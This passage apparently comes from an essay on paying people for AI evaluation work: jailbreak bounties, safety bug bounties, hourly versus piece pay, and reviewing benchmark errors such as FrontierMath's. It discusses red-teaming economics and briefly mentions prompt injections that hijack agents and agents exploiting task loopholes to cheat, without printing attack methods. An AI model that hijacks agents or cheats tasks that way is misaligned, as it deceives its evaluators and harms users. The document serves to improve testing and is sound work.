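Anthropic also paid more than it had promised. Two days into the test, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Two more people passed all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them a total of $25,000 for their effort. Entrants could not have counted on this extra $25,000 when they decided how long to spend on the test.

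Even with the extra prizes, Anthropic paid only about $15 for each of the roughly 3,700 hours that the 339 entrants spent searching. Hiring experts for the same time at $86 an hour would have cost about $318,000. The experts would probably have been more skilled on average, and Anthropic could have told them where to search and would have been entitled to their notes on what failed.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

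Before its public test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. This is useful evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it.

Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and 50 people each have an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the company initially put the chance that such a jailbreak existed at 50%, and nobody finds one, it should lower its estimate to about 27%. It would need 149 searchers to bring the chance that they all miss an existing jailbreak below 5%.

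These figures assume the searchers work independently. If the 50 people consist of five groups of ten, with everyone in a group trying the same ideas, the search is closer to five independent attempts, and the chance of a miss rises to 90%. Some finders may also keep quiet because they want to sell the jailbreak, publish it or avoid the non-disclosure agreement. If only 70% of finders report what they find, 50 independent searchers will fail to report an existing jailbreak 49% of the time.

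Hours measure the size of a search better than the number of people does. If people find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, a 3,000-hour search that finds none rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic's public test produced one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour search would find nothing 44% of the time. Both systems could therefore have been equally strong, even though the bounty went unclaimed and the later test produced a jailbreak.

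The systems differed, however. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic changed it before the public test. The public test also covered only chemical weapons, and its automated judge gave attackers quick feedback. An unclaimed bounty is evidence only about the version that people attacked, so a company that loosens its safeguards afterwards needs a new test.

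The deadline can also determine whether anyone claims a bounty. All four people who passed Anthropic's public test did so on the sixth or seventh day. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported thousands of hours of attacks and no winner.

A company should therefore publish the reward, the number of active searchers, their hours and the areas they covered. Anthropic counted people in the earlier bounty as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the safeguards had blocked them at least three times. Without such a rule, people who signed up and did nothing would make the search look more thorough than it was. Recording near misses would also help, because a safeguard that has never let through more than two answers out of ten is probably stronger than one that has often let through nine, even if nobody has won a bounty against either.

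### Complaints about payouts and rules

Much of the criticism concerns OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which doesn't cover jailbreaks. OpenAI launched it in March 2026 for problems such as hidden instructions that take control of a user's agent, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account bans (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay for other flaws that could directly harm users and have a clear fix.

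*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that this programme had rewarded only six findings. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly secure. Alternatively, few researchers may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have rejected too many reports. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. The author suggests publishing examples of both, with enough detail to guide researchers but not enough to help attackers.

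The post also criticises a rule that an attack on a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time could still hijack 100 of 1,000 agents that read the same web page. OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if they have a large effect, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke. The rule saves reviewers from investigating results they cannot reproduce. The terms would be fairer if they also stated the number of trials, because an attack that works exactly half the time has only a 62% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten trials.

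OpenAI says it excludes prohibited content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A programmer can usually repair the code behind a software flaw, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones open. Anthropic thinks making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and expects people to find many minor ones. A public bounty for all of them could become very expensive without making the model much safer.

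Claims of success also take work to check. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the replies had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, so an outside judge would have been more convincing. But the case shows why a buyer should require a record from the tested system, not just a screenshot.

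These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they are weaker when a jailbreak reveals dangerous information. Private bounties cover some of those jailbreaks, although their entry rules exclude people with no record in the field. The post suggests letting newcomers show their skill on a test system without sensitive information before they sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company could do this cheaply by using an old model with harmless secrets.

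OpenAI now offers a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, twice the $50,000 it offers for a universal jailbreak, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Good reports earn a multiple of the base reward, and people who keep contributing can earn loyalty bonuses. When OpenAI raised these rewards in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting an award. It also promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days, which gives researchers less reason to delay a report in the hope of a higher reward.

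## Hourly and salaried work

A company that pays red teamers for their time can decide where they look and ask for a record of everything they tried. If it posts a bounty instead, it hears only about the attacks that worked and has to guess how thoroughly people searched. But paying for time includes paying for hours when they find nothing, so it makes sense only when the extra control is worth the money.

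### When to pay for time

*Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) describes a simple model of whether to pay workers for their individual output. Workers differ in how much they produce, and measuring their output costs money. A firm that doesn't measure output pays everyone the average value of what its workers produce. A firm that measures output pays each worker the value of their own, minus the cost of measuring it. If measurement is cheap, the best workers go to the firm that measures.

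Suppose question writers' work is worth between $60 and $140 an hour, evenly spread, and a buyer who pays by the hour offers the average, $100. If checking the work costs $20 for each hour of writing, the best writer could earn $120 an hour from a buyer who pays by output. The best writers leave, the average falls, and the hourly buyer has to cut the rate, which drives out more writers. This stops when the only writers left are those whose work is worth less than $100 an hour, and they are paid $80. If checking costs $40 or more, no writer gains by leaving.

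Checking can easily cost that much. If a question takes four hours to write and two experts each spend an hour solving it at $86 an hour, the check costs $43 for each hour of writing. Some faults also take months or years to appear. Lazear and Shaw give the example of a bank that pays loan officers by the number of loans they make and has more borrowers default several years later. Critics were still finding wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam months after its release.

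Paying for time also lets a buyer test systematically, whereas a bounty hunter has no reason to keep working on a combination of harm and method that looks hopeless. The airline booking assistant from the earlier example has 16 such combinations, and a buyer could assign ten hours to each for $14,400 at $90 an hour. A search that finds nothing is still informative, as an unclaimed bounty is. If ten hours on a combination produce no successes, the success rate is unlikely to be above about one every 3.3 hours.

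Sensitive access is another reason to pay by the hour or by salary. Someone testing an unreleased model may see it with its safeguards switched off or read dangerous replies. Six people on contracts are easier to vet and supervise than several hundred bounty hunters.

### What the buyer gives up

Idle time can be expensive. If a company employs red teamers for 48 weeks a year at $90 an hour but has models ready for them in only 30 of those weeks, it pays $144 per hour of red teaming. Red teamers with the right expertise could check other people's items in the quiet weeks.

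A minimum standard helps prevent slacking, but one standard rarely suits everyone. Lazear shows that a firm paying a single hourly wage has to set a standard that is too high for its weakest workers and too low for its strongest. A quota of two questions a week, for example, might force a slow writer to skip checks while a fast writer meets the quota by Tuesday.

A small permanent team also has fewer viewpoints. Bug hunters tend to run out of ideas on any one system, and salaried red teamers probably do too. Hiring more people for fewer hours each would help, but each person needs training. If onboarding takes five paid hours per person, training 16 people takes 80 of the 160 hours in the airline example, while training four takes 20.

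People who depend on the company for their income may also hesitate to report a flaw that would delay a release. Sending reports to someone outside the product team and fixing the contract's length in advance would reduce that pressure, though anyone hoping for another contract would still feel some of it.

### The windscreen fitters

The best-known study of a move away from hourly pay concerns Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its fitters from hourly wages to a rate of about $20 for each piece of glass they installed. It also guaranteed them about $11 an hour, close to their old wage, if they earned less than that at the new rate.

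Lazear reported in his 2000 article that output per worker rose by 44%. The 36% in the 1996 version is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary rise of about 43%. To see how much of the gain came from harder work, Lazear compared the same fitters before and after the switch. Their output rose by 20% on the logarithmic scale, which is five-ninths of the 36% total and equivalent to an ordinary rise of about 22%.

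Most of the rest seems to have come from changes in staff. Turnover rose overall, but the most productive fitters became less likely to leave. Paid sick time fell by almost 60%, and nearly all of that drop came from different people doing the job. Some of the gain may also reflect the order in which Safelite moved people to the new scheme. Lazear and Shaw later attributed roughly half of the gain to harder work and half to better staff.

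Both the fitters and their employer gained financially. A given fitter's pay rose by about 10%, while the average labour cost per piece of glass fell from $44 to $35. Lazear and Shaw also describe an experiment with tree planters, which found a similar gain of about 20% from replacing a fixed wage with a piece rate.

Windscreen fitting suits piece rates unusually well. A badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon, and the firm knew who had installed it, so the fitter had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass. But a wrong answer key may go unnoticed for years, and by then the writer may have moved on. Customers also decide which cars need new glass, whereas question writers usually choose their own topics and can keep to the easy ones. Lazear warned that professional jobs may not suit piecework as well.

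Higher output doesn't always mean higher profit. Lazear and Shaw cite a study by Freeman and Kleiner of a switch from piece rates to salaries. Productivity fell but profits rose, because the piece rates had undermined other goals, such as keeping inventory low. A benchmark builder might similarly accept fewer questions if fewer of them had wrong answer keys.

Buyers could still copy Safelite's guaranteed wage. At the average rates, a fitter had to install more than four pieces of glass in an eight-hour day to earn more than the guarantee, and fitters averaged about three. Many therefore received the guaranteed wage, while the fastest could earn more. Epoch's monthly base pay gave the mathematicians who wrote its questions some of the same protection.

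### Why METR paid by the hour

METR had to choose between hourly pay and bonuses when it studied how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they already worked on, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

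METR paid developers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work on the tasks, or roughly $74,000 in total. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each completed task, which would have encouraged people to work quickly. They decided against it because developers could have split tasks into smaller pieces or lowered their standards. With a $300 bonus, splitting one task into four would raise the payment to $1,200 for the same work.

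Hourly pay can encourage people to work slowly, but it probably did little harm in METR's study of developers working with and without AI. The developers chose tasks they wanted to finish anyway, and they earned the same rate in both conditions. METR also planned to limit paid development to around 40 hours per person and asked for screen recordings. When METR timed people on its own agent tasks, it paid bonuses for speed. Those tasks had fixed contents and a test for success, so people could not shrink them to finish sooner.

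In August 2025 METR began a second study, which paid developers $50 an hour. It collected data from 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first study. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable because many developers were declining to take part. The main reason was that they didn't want to do half their work without AI, but METR thought the lower pay had probably contributed.

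Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. A developer whose time is worth $100 an hour loses $900 on those 18 extra hours if the study pays $50 an hour, and gains $900 if it pays $150.

The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

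AI tools improved in the same months as the pay cut, so the study can't show how much of this the cut caused. But it shows how a low rate could leave a gap that can't be seen in the finished work. Question writers on a low hourly rate might avoid topics that require tedious derivations, while every question they submit could still be sound. A buyer should therefore record which experts decline, which topics they avoid and why.

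### Rates and terms in 2026

Advertised rates for similar work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job listings of data platforms, which recruit people to write and grade material for AI developers. On 4 December 2026, the median for red teaming and AI safety work open to US residents was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. The table compares the median rates of individual platforms.

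| Work open to US residents | A lower-paying platform | A higher-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and AI safety | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
| Mathematics and science | $37 (Invisible) | $114 (AfterQuery) |
| Law, medicine and finance | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) |

The categories are broad, so some of the gap probably reflects different tasks and qualifications. A red-teaming job could mean typing rude messages to a chatbot or probing a model's knowledge of virology. The figures are also advertised rates, and people may earn less once they count unpaid time.

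Scarce specialists can earn much more than the median. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) also describes platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. A buyer who offers $90 an hour in every field may therefore attract many programmers but few lawyers.

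Hourly rates also help writers judge an offer per item. Outlier's *Humanity's Finest*, an advertisement for writers of problems beyond doctoral level, offers up to $540 for each problem and solution. Even at $540, someone who could earn $90 an hour elsewhere would lose money if each problem took more than six hours, or more than three if the buyer accepted only half of them. Three hours is a short time to invent a problem that the best models can't solve and check its answer.

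Outlier hires its writers as freelancers. An expert who earned $90 an hour for 40 hours a week would make about $173,000 in 48 weeks, but only about $86,000 if projects filled half of those weeks. A $120,000 salary could be better for someone who needs a steady income, for example to pay a mortgage, and the buyer could count on having that person next month.

### Disputes over pay and conditions

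Contractors bear much of the risk that a project will end. In November 2025, Mercor closed a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that contractors earning $21 an hour were then offered work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes the two projects as extremely similar.

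In its offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 40 hours a week at $21 would need to work 52.5 hours at $16 to earn the same. Several contractors said they had expected Musen to last until the end of the year. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a repost of Business Insider's report, Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say which details it disputed. It also stressed that the work is temporary and tied to projects.

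The rates on Musen were far below those for specialists, but better-paid contractors face the same uncertainty. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer it calls Katya. An advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's site, but she found it suspicious and didn't apply. A few weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply. To join her first project, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it.

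Katya's next offer came on a Sunday evening, and her onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid that this project would disappear too, she worked until she had to sleep. Hourly pay is supposed to give people time to be careful, but it may not if they think the hours could run out at any moment. A buyer could promise a minimum number of hours or a week's paid notice. At $45 an hour, 20 hours of notice would cost $900 per person.

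Workers also complain about unpaid preparation. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union group AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of American data workers. Five unpaid hours of training before a 20-hour project effectively reduce a $50 hourly rate to $40. METR, by contrast, paid the developers in its study for time spent on onboarding and feedback calls.

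The union report also lists a lack of mental health protections. Red teamers may have to read violent or sexual material for hours to find out whether a safeguard works. If they earn money only for successful attacks, they lose income whenever they take a break or refuse a topic. A buyer who pays by the hour can include breaks and counselling in paid time and let people switch topics without losing income.

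### Does paying for results make human data worse?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that buyers rely too much on money. Their position paper also circulates as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*. In their account, people who start out interested in a task gradually come to see the reward as their reason for doing it. As their interest fades, the buyer adds incentives and controls. People then look for shortcuts, such as having a language model do the task, and the buyer tightens the controls again.

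The paper presents no new experiment. Its clearest evidence is a 1973 study by Lepper and colleagues of preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children drew for a promised reward, some received a surprise reward, and others received nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had been promised one chose to draw less than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse.

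Lazear drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Safelite data, writing that they refuted claims that paying for output reduces it. The two findings are compatible, because Lepper's team measured how much children drew after the rewards had ended, while Lazear measured output while the pay continued. Safelite could also make fitters pay for bad work. Expert question writers fall between the children and the fitters, because many enjoy inventing hard problems but few would spend a month checking other people's answer keys for enjoyment.

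Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where volunteers produce a great deal of useful material. But these sites differ from paid platforms in many ways besides money, and their contributors write about whatever interests them. A buyer who needs questions on horse medicine or building codes can't wait for volunteers to choose those topics. Santy and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards based on interest appeal to some groups more than others and could leave some people out.

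Their definition of quality also suits tests poorly. They associate good data with natural behaviour, which makes sense for a buyer who wants to know how people ordinarily talk. But someone has to check an answer key deliberately, even if that feels unnatural.

The worry about shortcuts applies more directly. Suppose a question normally takes two hours to write and pays $180. A writer who lets a model draft it in 20 minutes earns $540 an hour instead of $90. Under hourly pay, the same shortcut earns nothing extra unless the writer reports hours they didn't work. But hourly pay doesn't resolve the whole objection, because monitoring software and rigid instructions can also make people feel that the work isn't their own. Santy and colleagues would prefer buyers to give contributors more freedom and use small rewards as encouragement.

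Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain the same fall in quality without any loss of interest, since people put more effort into whatever earns the bonus. In their model, writers go back to checking their answers as carefully as before when the bonus ends, but if Santy and colleagues are right, quality would only partly recover. A buyer could test this by paying all its writers hourly, giving a randomly chosen half a temporary bonus for questions that models fail, and using blind solving to compare the two groups' error rates after the bonus ends.

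## Paying for checking

Most pay schemes work only if someone catches faulty items, and that person also needs a reason to do the job well. Buyers often make review a side duty. Epoch's question writers, for example, reviewed one another's problems for no pay beyond their base salary. FrontierMath's later history suggests how much such review can miss.

### FrontierMath's error count

Before Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch considered this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks, but said it would expand its expert review and its *error bounty*, a reward for reporting mistakes.

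The announcement didn't state how much the bounty paid or who could claim it. Nearly all the problems were private, so few outsiders could have looked for mistakes. Even the public ones received little scrutiny. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula that took five minutes to spot. The problem had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the mistake. The problem's author confirmed it, but thought models had basically understood the intended question.

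By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it cited an original error rate estimate of 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems in the first three tiers at least once, and Epoch guessed that with repeated attempts this share would level off below 70%. After allowing for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for models at the time.

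In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. On 12 June it released version 2, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page lists the changes.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
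|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a flawless model would have scored only about 67% on the old version, unless some of its answers matched wrong answer keys by chance. The ceiling Epoch estimated in 2025 may therefore have reflected the faulty problems as much as the models' limits.

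### What was wrong, and what it did to scores

A problem could have an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer key or a faulty verification script. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes two cases from January 2026. In one, the script had an error, and regrading gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. The test had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

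Epoch also corrected the wording of a public problem. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written, but the writer had meant to ask a different one.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors that version 2 addressed as "small but critical". A commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, attributes many of them to lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. This account is second-hand and gives no counts, but such slips would fit Epoch's description. Errors in the checking code are another reason to run reviewers' answers through it.

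All scores rose on version 2, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38% on the old version. Fable 5 is a newer model, so this comparison can't separate better mathematics from better answer keys. But the corrections alone could produce a gap that large, since a model that solves 87% of the sound problems and fails every faulty one would have scored about 50% on the old first three tiers.

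The ranking probably stayed the same because the faulty problems lowered every model's score by a similar proportion. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better can therefore tolerate more errors than one who wants to know how close models are to mastering a subject.

### Why a spot check can look reassuring

Reviewers count only the errors they notice. If they raise no false alarms,

observed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

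The second reviewers found an error rate of 5% in Epoch's early subsample, while the true rate in the later set was 42%. If the problems in the two sets were comparable, the reviewers would have caught about 12% of the errors.

The samples were not strictly comparable, because Epoch added problems after November 2024, including all of Tier 4, and fixed some errors. The 2026 audit may also have counted faults that the first reviewers would have considered harmless. Counting only the third of problems flagged for fatal errors raises the implied detection rate to 15%. Bad luck in choosing the subsample is an unlikely explanation, because even if it had contained only 20 problems, one of them faulty, the 95% range for the true share of faulty problems would have stopped at about 25%.

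When reviewers catch few errors, adding more of the same kind is expensive. If each reviewer independently catches 12% of errors, it takes 18 to catch 90%. If a more thorough check catches 70%, two reviewers are enough. At Mercor's average of $86 an hour, 18 one-hour reviews cost $1,548 per problem, while two people who each spend five hours solving it cost $860. Before deciding which kind of review to buy, a buyer can measure the detection rate by planting known errors, as Guo did with image labels.

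### A full test run by a second person

METR required a more thorough check for most of the agent tasks in its bounty. Someone other than the author had to attempt the task with the same files, software and instructions that an AI agent would have, knowing nothing about the solution beyond the prompt. For a software task, this tester needed at least a few years of programming experience.

The tester kept a timed log, saved intermediate versions of any code, and answered review questions at the end. METR could later start an agent from one of those versions to see how it performed with part of the work already done. The tester's run could also expose missing files that made the task impossible, or a loophole that let an agent cheat. But an honest tester may never look for loopholes, so a buyer could pay someone else to spend an hour trying to pass without doing the work.

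METR accepted two cheaper checks. If a task came from work the author had already completed, such as a homework assignment, the author had evidence that it was clear and solvable. The author then only had to start the task in its software environment and submit a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, to confirm that each received the expected score. For tasks too long to test in full, a tester could read the instructions, explore the files, describe an approach and work through the task with hints or partial solutions.

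Under the second option, the longest tasks get the lightest check, even though writers earn the most for them when pay depends on solving time. The review of Humanity's Last Exam had the same weakness. A buyer who pays more for harder items should increase the review budget at the same rate.

Blind solving, in which someone tests a question by answering it without seeing the answer key, becomes unreliable when even experts often fail. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the most informative human baseline for that benchmark between 30% and 50%, although the data come from a small and unrepresentative part of it. If a solver has a 40% chance of solving a sound problem, a failure is weak evidence that the answer key is wrong.

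A solver's success is much more informative than a failure, because Epoch designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. One independent answer that matches the key is therefore strong evidence that the key is correct. Three solvers with a 40% chance each would confirm about 78% of the correct keys, or fewer if they all find the same problems hard. At five hours each, they would cost $1,290 per problem, which is more than Epoch's top bonus of $1,000 for writing one. For the hardest problems, a cheaper compromise is to let solvers ask for a hint after a few hours.

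### Held-back pay and rewards for errors

Checks can also affect how carefully people write. METR held back the whole bounty until a task had a documented test run. A buyer of questions could pay half on delivery and the rest once solvers have confirmed the answer key.

The amount a buyer should hold back depends on what share of errors its review catches. Suppose an extra hour of checking lowers the chance that a question is faulty from 20% to 5%, and the writer values that hour at $86. If the buyer's review catches 70% of errors, the extra hour raises the writer's chance of receiving the held-back money by 10.5 percentage points (0.15 × 0.7). The buyer must hold back about $820 to make the hour worthwhile. If the review catches only 12% of errors, the buyer must hold back almost $4,800. Few buyers could withhold that much on a single question, so they need to improve their review first.

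Holding back pay also shifts risk to the writer, who may lose money when a reviewer wrongly rejects a sound question. A fixed deadline and a right of appeal would limit that risk. However, no reasonable deadline would have been late enough to catch FrontierMath's errors, since the full audit came 19 months after the announcement.

An error bounty can stay open for longer. Its main difficulty is that people who check a sound problem earn nothing. Suppose checking a problem takes three hours, worth $258 at $86 an hour, and catches half of all errors. Readers who believe that 5% of the problems are faulty would need a reward of about $10,300 to break even, while those who believe that 42% are faulty would need about $1,230. Publishing a low estimate of the error rate therefore reduces the incentive to check, and the reward has to rise as the remaining errors become rarer.

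A buyer can instead pay a fee for each problem checked, plus a smaller reward for each confirmed error. This also produces a record of which problems people have checked and found sound. But if the reward is large, a writer could plant a mistake and have a friend report it. Taking part of the reward out of the writer's held-back pay makes this less profitable.

### Hidden questions with known answers

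A company can also use hidden test questions to decide whether to pay a bonus. Liu and colleagues analyse such a scheme for annotators, who might label training data by choosing the better of two replies. The company can't see how much effort an annotator makes, so it estimates the effort from n answers to the test questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. Liu and colleagues assume that the annotator knows this rule, dislikes risk and finds each additional bit of effort more burdensome than the last.

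Extra hidden questions help the company much less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If annotators kept their effort fixed at a level safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of hidden questions, n. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can save effort by slacking, and will slack until failure becomes a real risk again, so the company has to adjust the mark to prevent this. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 10 hidden questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

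A similar bonus can work for question writers. The buyer doesn't know the right answers in advance, but can sample ten of a writer's finished questions and have experts solve them. If the writer gets the bonus only when all ten are correct, a writer with a 5% error rate passes 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with a 20% error rate passes 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A $500 bonus is therefore worth about $246 more to the careful writer. The next table compares this rule with two more forgiving ones, assuming the experts catch every error.

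| Rule for the bonus | Passes with 5% errors | With 10% errors | With 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, none wrong | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 10 items, at most one wrong | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| 30 items, at most three wrong | 94% | 65% | 12% |

The strict ten-item rule denies the bonus to a fairly careful writer 40% of the time, which could drive good people away. The 30-item rule is fairer and still stops most careless writers, but it costs three times as much to run. It also leaves room for slacking, as in Liu and colleagues' model. A writer with 2% errors passes more than 99% of the time, and letting errors rise to 5% lowers the expected value of a $500 bonus by only about $29.

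All of these rules are much weaker when the experts miss many errors. If they catch only 12% of errors, a writer with errors in 20% of items passes the strict ten-item rule 78% of the time.

Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred hidden questions for annotators, because people may learn to recognise a smaller set. They choose the questions with a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and select the pairs with the most confident predictions. Experts can then remove any pairs that are still debatable.

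They also ran an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding online study participants. Some of the hidden questions were ordinary-looking ones chosen by this method. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common way to catch inattentive people in surveys. The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones more clearly. This supports using disguised questions, but it doesn't measure how much a bonus improves anyone's work.

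A reward model's confidence is unlikely to help choose hidden items for testing reviewers of research mathematics. Benchmark builders can instead use the original versions of faulty problems they have already corrected. A problem with a lost minus sign, for example, looks just like the others, and the buyer already knows which error the reviewer should find.

### Reviewers with a stake in the result

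METR let authors find their own testers and split the bounty with them. A tester due a third of a $3,000 bounty loses $1,000 by reporting a fault that nobody can fix. Reporting a fixable fault costs the tester less, because the author can repair the task and both can still be paid. The arrangement saves the buyer from recruiting testers in unfamiliar fields, but it biases testers towards accepting tasks. A buyer could let authors nominate testers and then pay those testers directly, whatever they find.

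Paying reviewers for each rejection creates the opposite bias. A reviewer who earns $50 per rejected question has a reason to reject one over a convention that every specialist would take for granted. The buyer should pay only for a specific error that a third person confirms, and that person should earn the same whether or not they confirm it. A flat fee per item avoids both biases but encourages people to hurry, so it works better if the buyer hides some faulty items in the pile.

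The influence of friendship between reviewer and writer is harder to remove. The buyer can assign reviewers at random and hide the writer's name, but in a field with a dozen specialists the reviewer may still recognise who wrote the problem. A reviewer from a neighbouring field may be more independent but will need more paid hours.

At the 2025 meeting for Tier 4, Epoch AI planned for mathematicians to discuss their problem designs with colleagues in the closest research areas. These discussions can improve a problem, but a colleague who has heard the solution can no longer solve it blind. Since 19 of the tier's 50 problems later needed correction or removal, it seems worth keeping at least one qualified person out of each discussion so they can attempt the problem blind.

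### What AI review changes

AI can make a thorough review much cheaper by flagging the items that experts should check. Having one expert spend five hours on each of FrontierMath's 350 problems would cost about $150,000 at $86 an hour. If a model flagged 117 of them and an expert needed an hour to judge each flag, the human work would cost about $10,000. The saving would be smaller if Epoch's experts needed longer, or if many flags were false.

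This method misses an error when the model makes the same mistake as the writer, because the model's answer then matches the wrong key. An audit that looks only at problems a model failed can also raise that model's score but never lower it, because it never takes away a point for matching a wrong key. To correct for this, the buyer can have experts solve a random sample of the problems that no model flagged. Forty problems at five hours each would cost $17,200, more than judging the flags, but would give an estimate of how many errors the AI review missed.

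*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use even less human time. One model writes a question and its own answer, and another model, the critic, looks for faults. The critic must make a specific claim and supply evidence that someone can check without reading the whole solution, such as a counterexample to one step or two readings of the question that lead to different answers.

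The two models can debate the claim before a panel of other models votes on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, people read the claim, the evidence and the debate, and decide only whether that claim is right. If a claim against the question or its answer is upheld, the protocol drops the question. A second model then answers the remaining questions, and the first can challenge its answers in the same way.

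Marro and colleagues tested the protocol in mathematics with eight models. The scores were stable and correlated well with existing measures of ability, and rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. The protocol is designed to compare models, but a buyer could use the same steps to review questions written by people. If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge a disputed claim, each decision costs about $29.

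Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct, since the critics may have missed the error. The judges could also agree on a wrong verdict, so the buyer should send a few of the unanimous votes to people as well. The method suits mathematics and programming, where one counterexample can settle a dispute. It would work less well for a medical question on which good studies conflict.

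In some areas of mathematics, people no longer need to check answers because a computer can. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems stated in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Google project had already translated 50 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch directed AI to translate the other 18. A person still has to check that each statement matches the intended problem, but if it does, any proof that passes Lean's checks is sound. Epoch warns that it lacks expertise in Lean and may have made errors in the statements. A buyer using this approach would spend the review budget on people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics.

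## Combining the schemes within a budget

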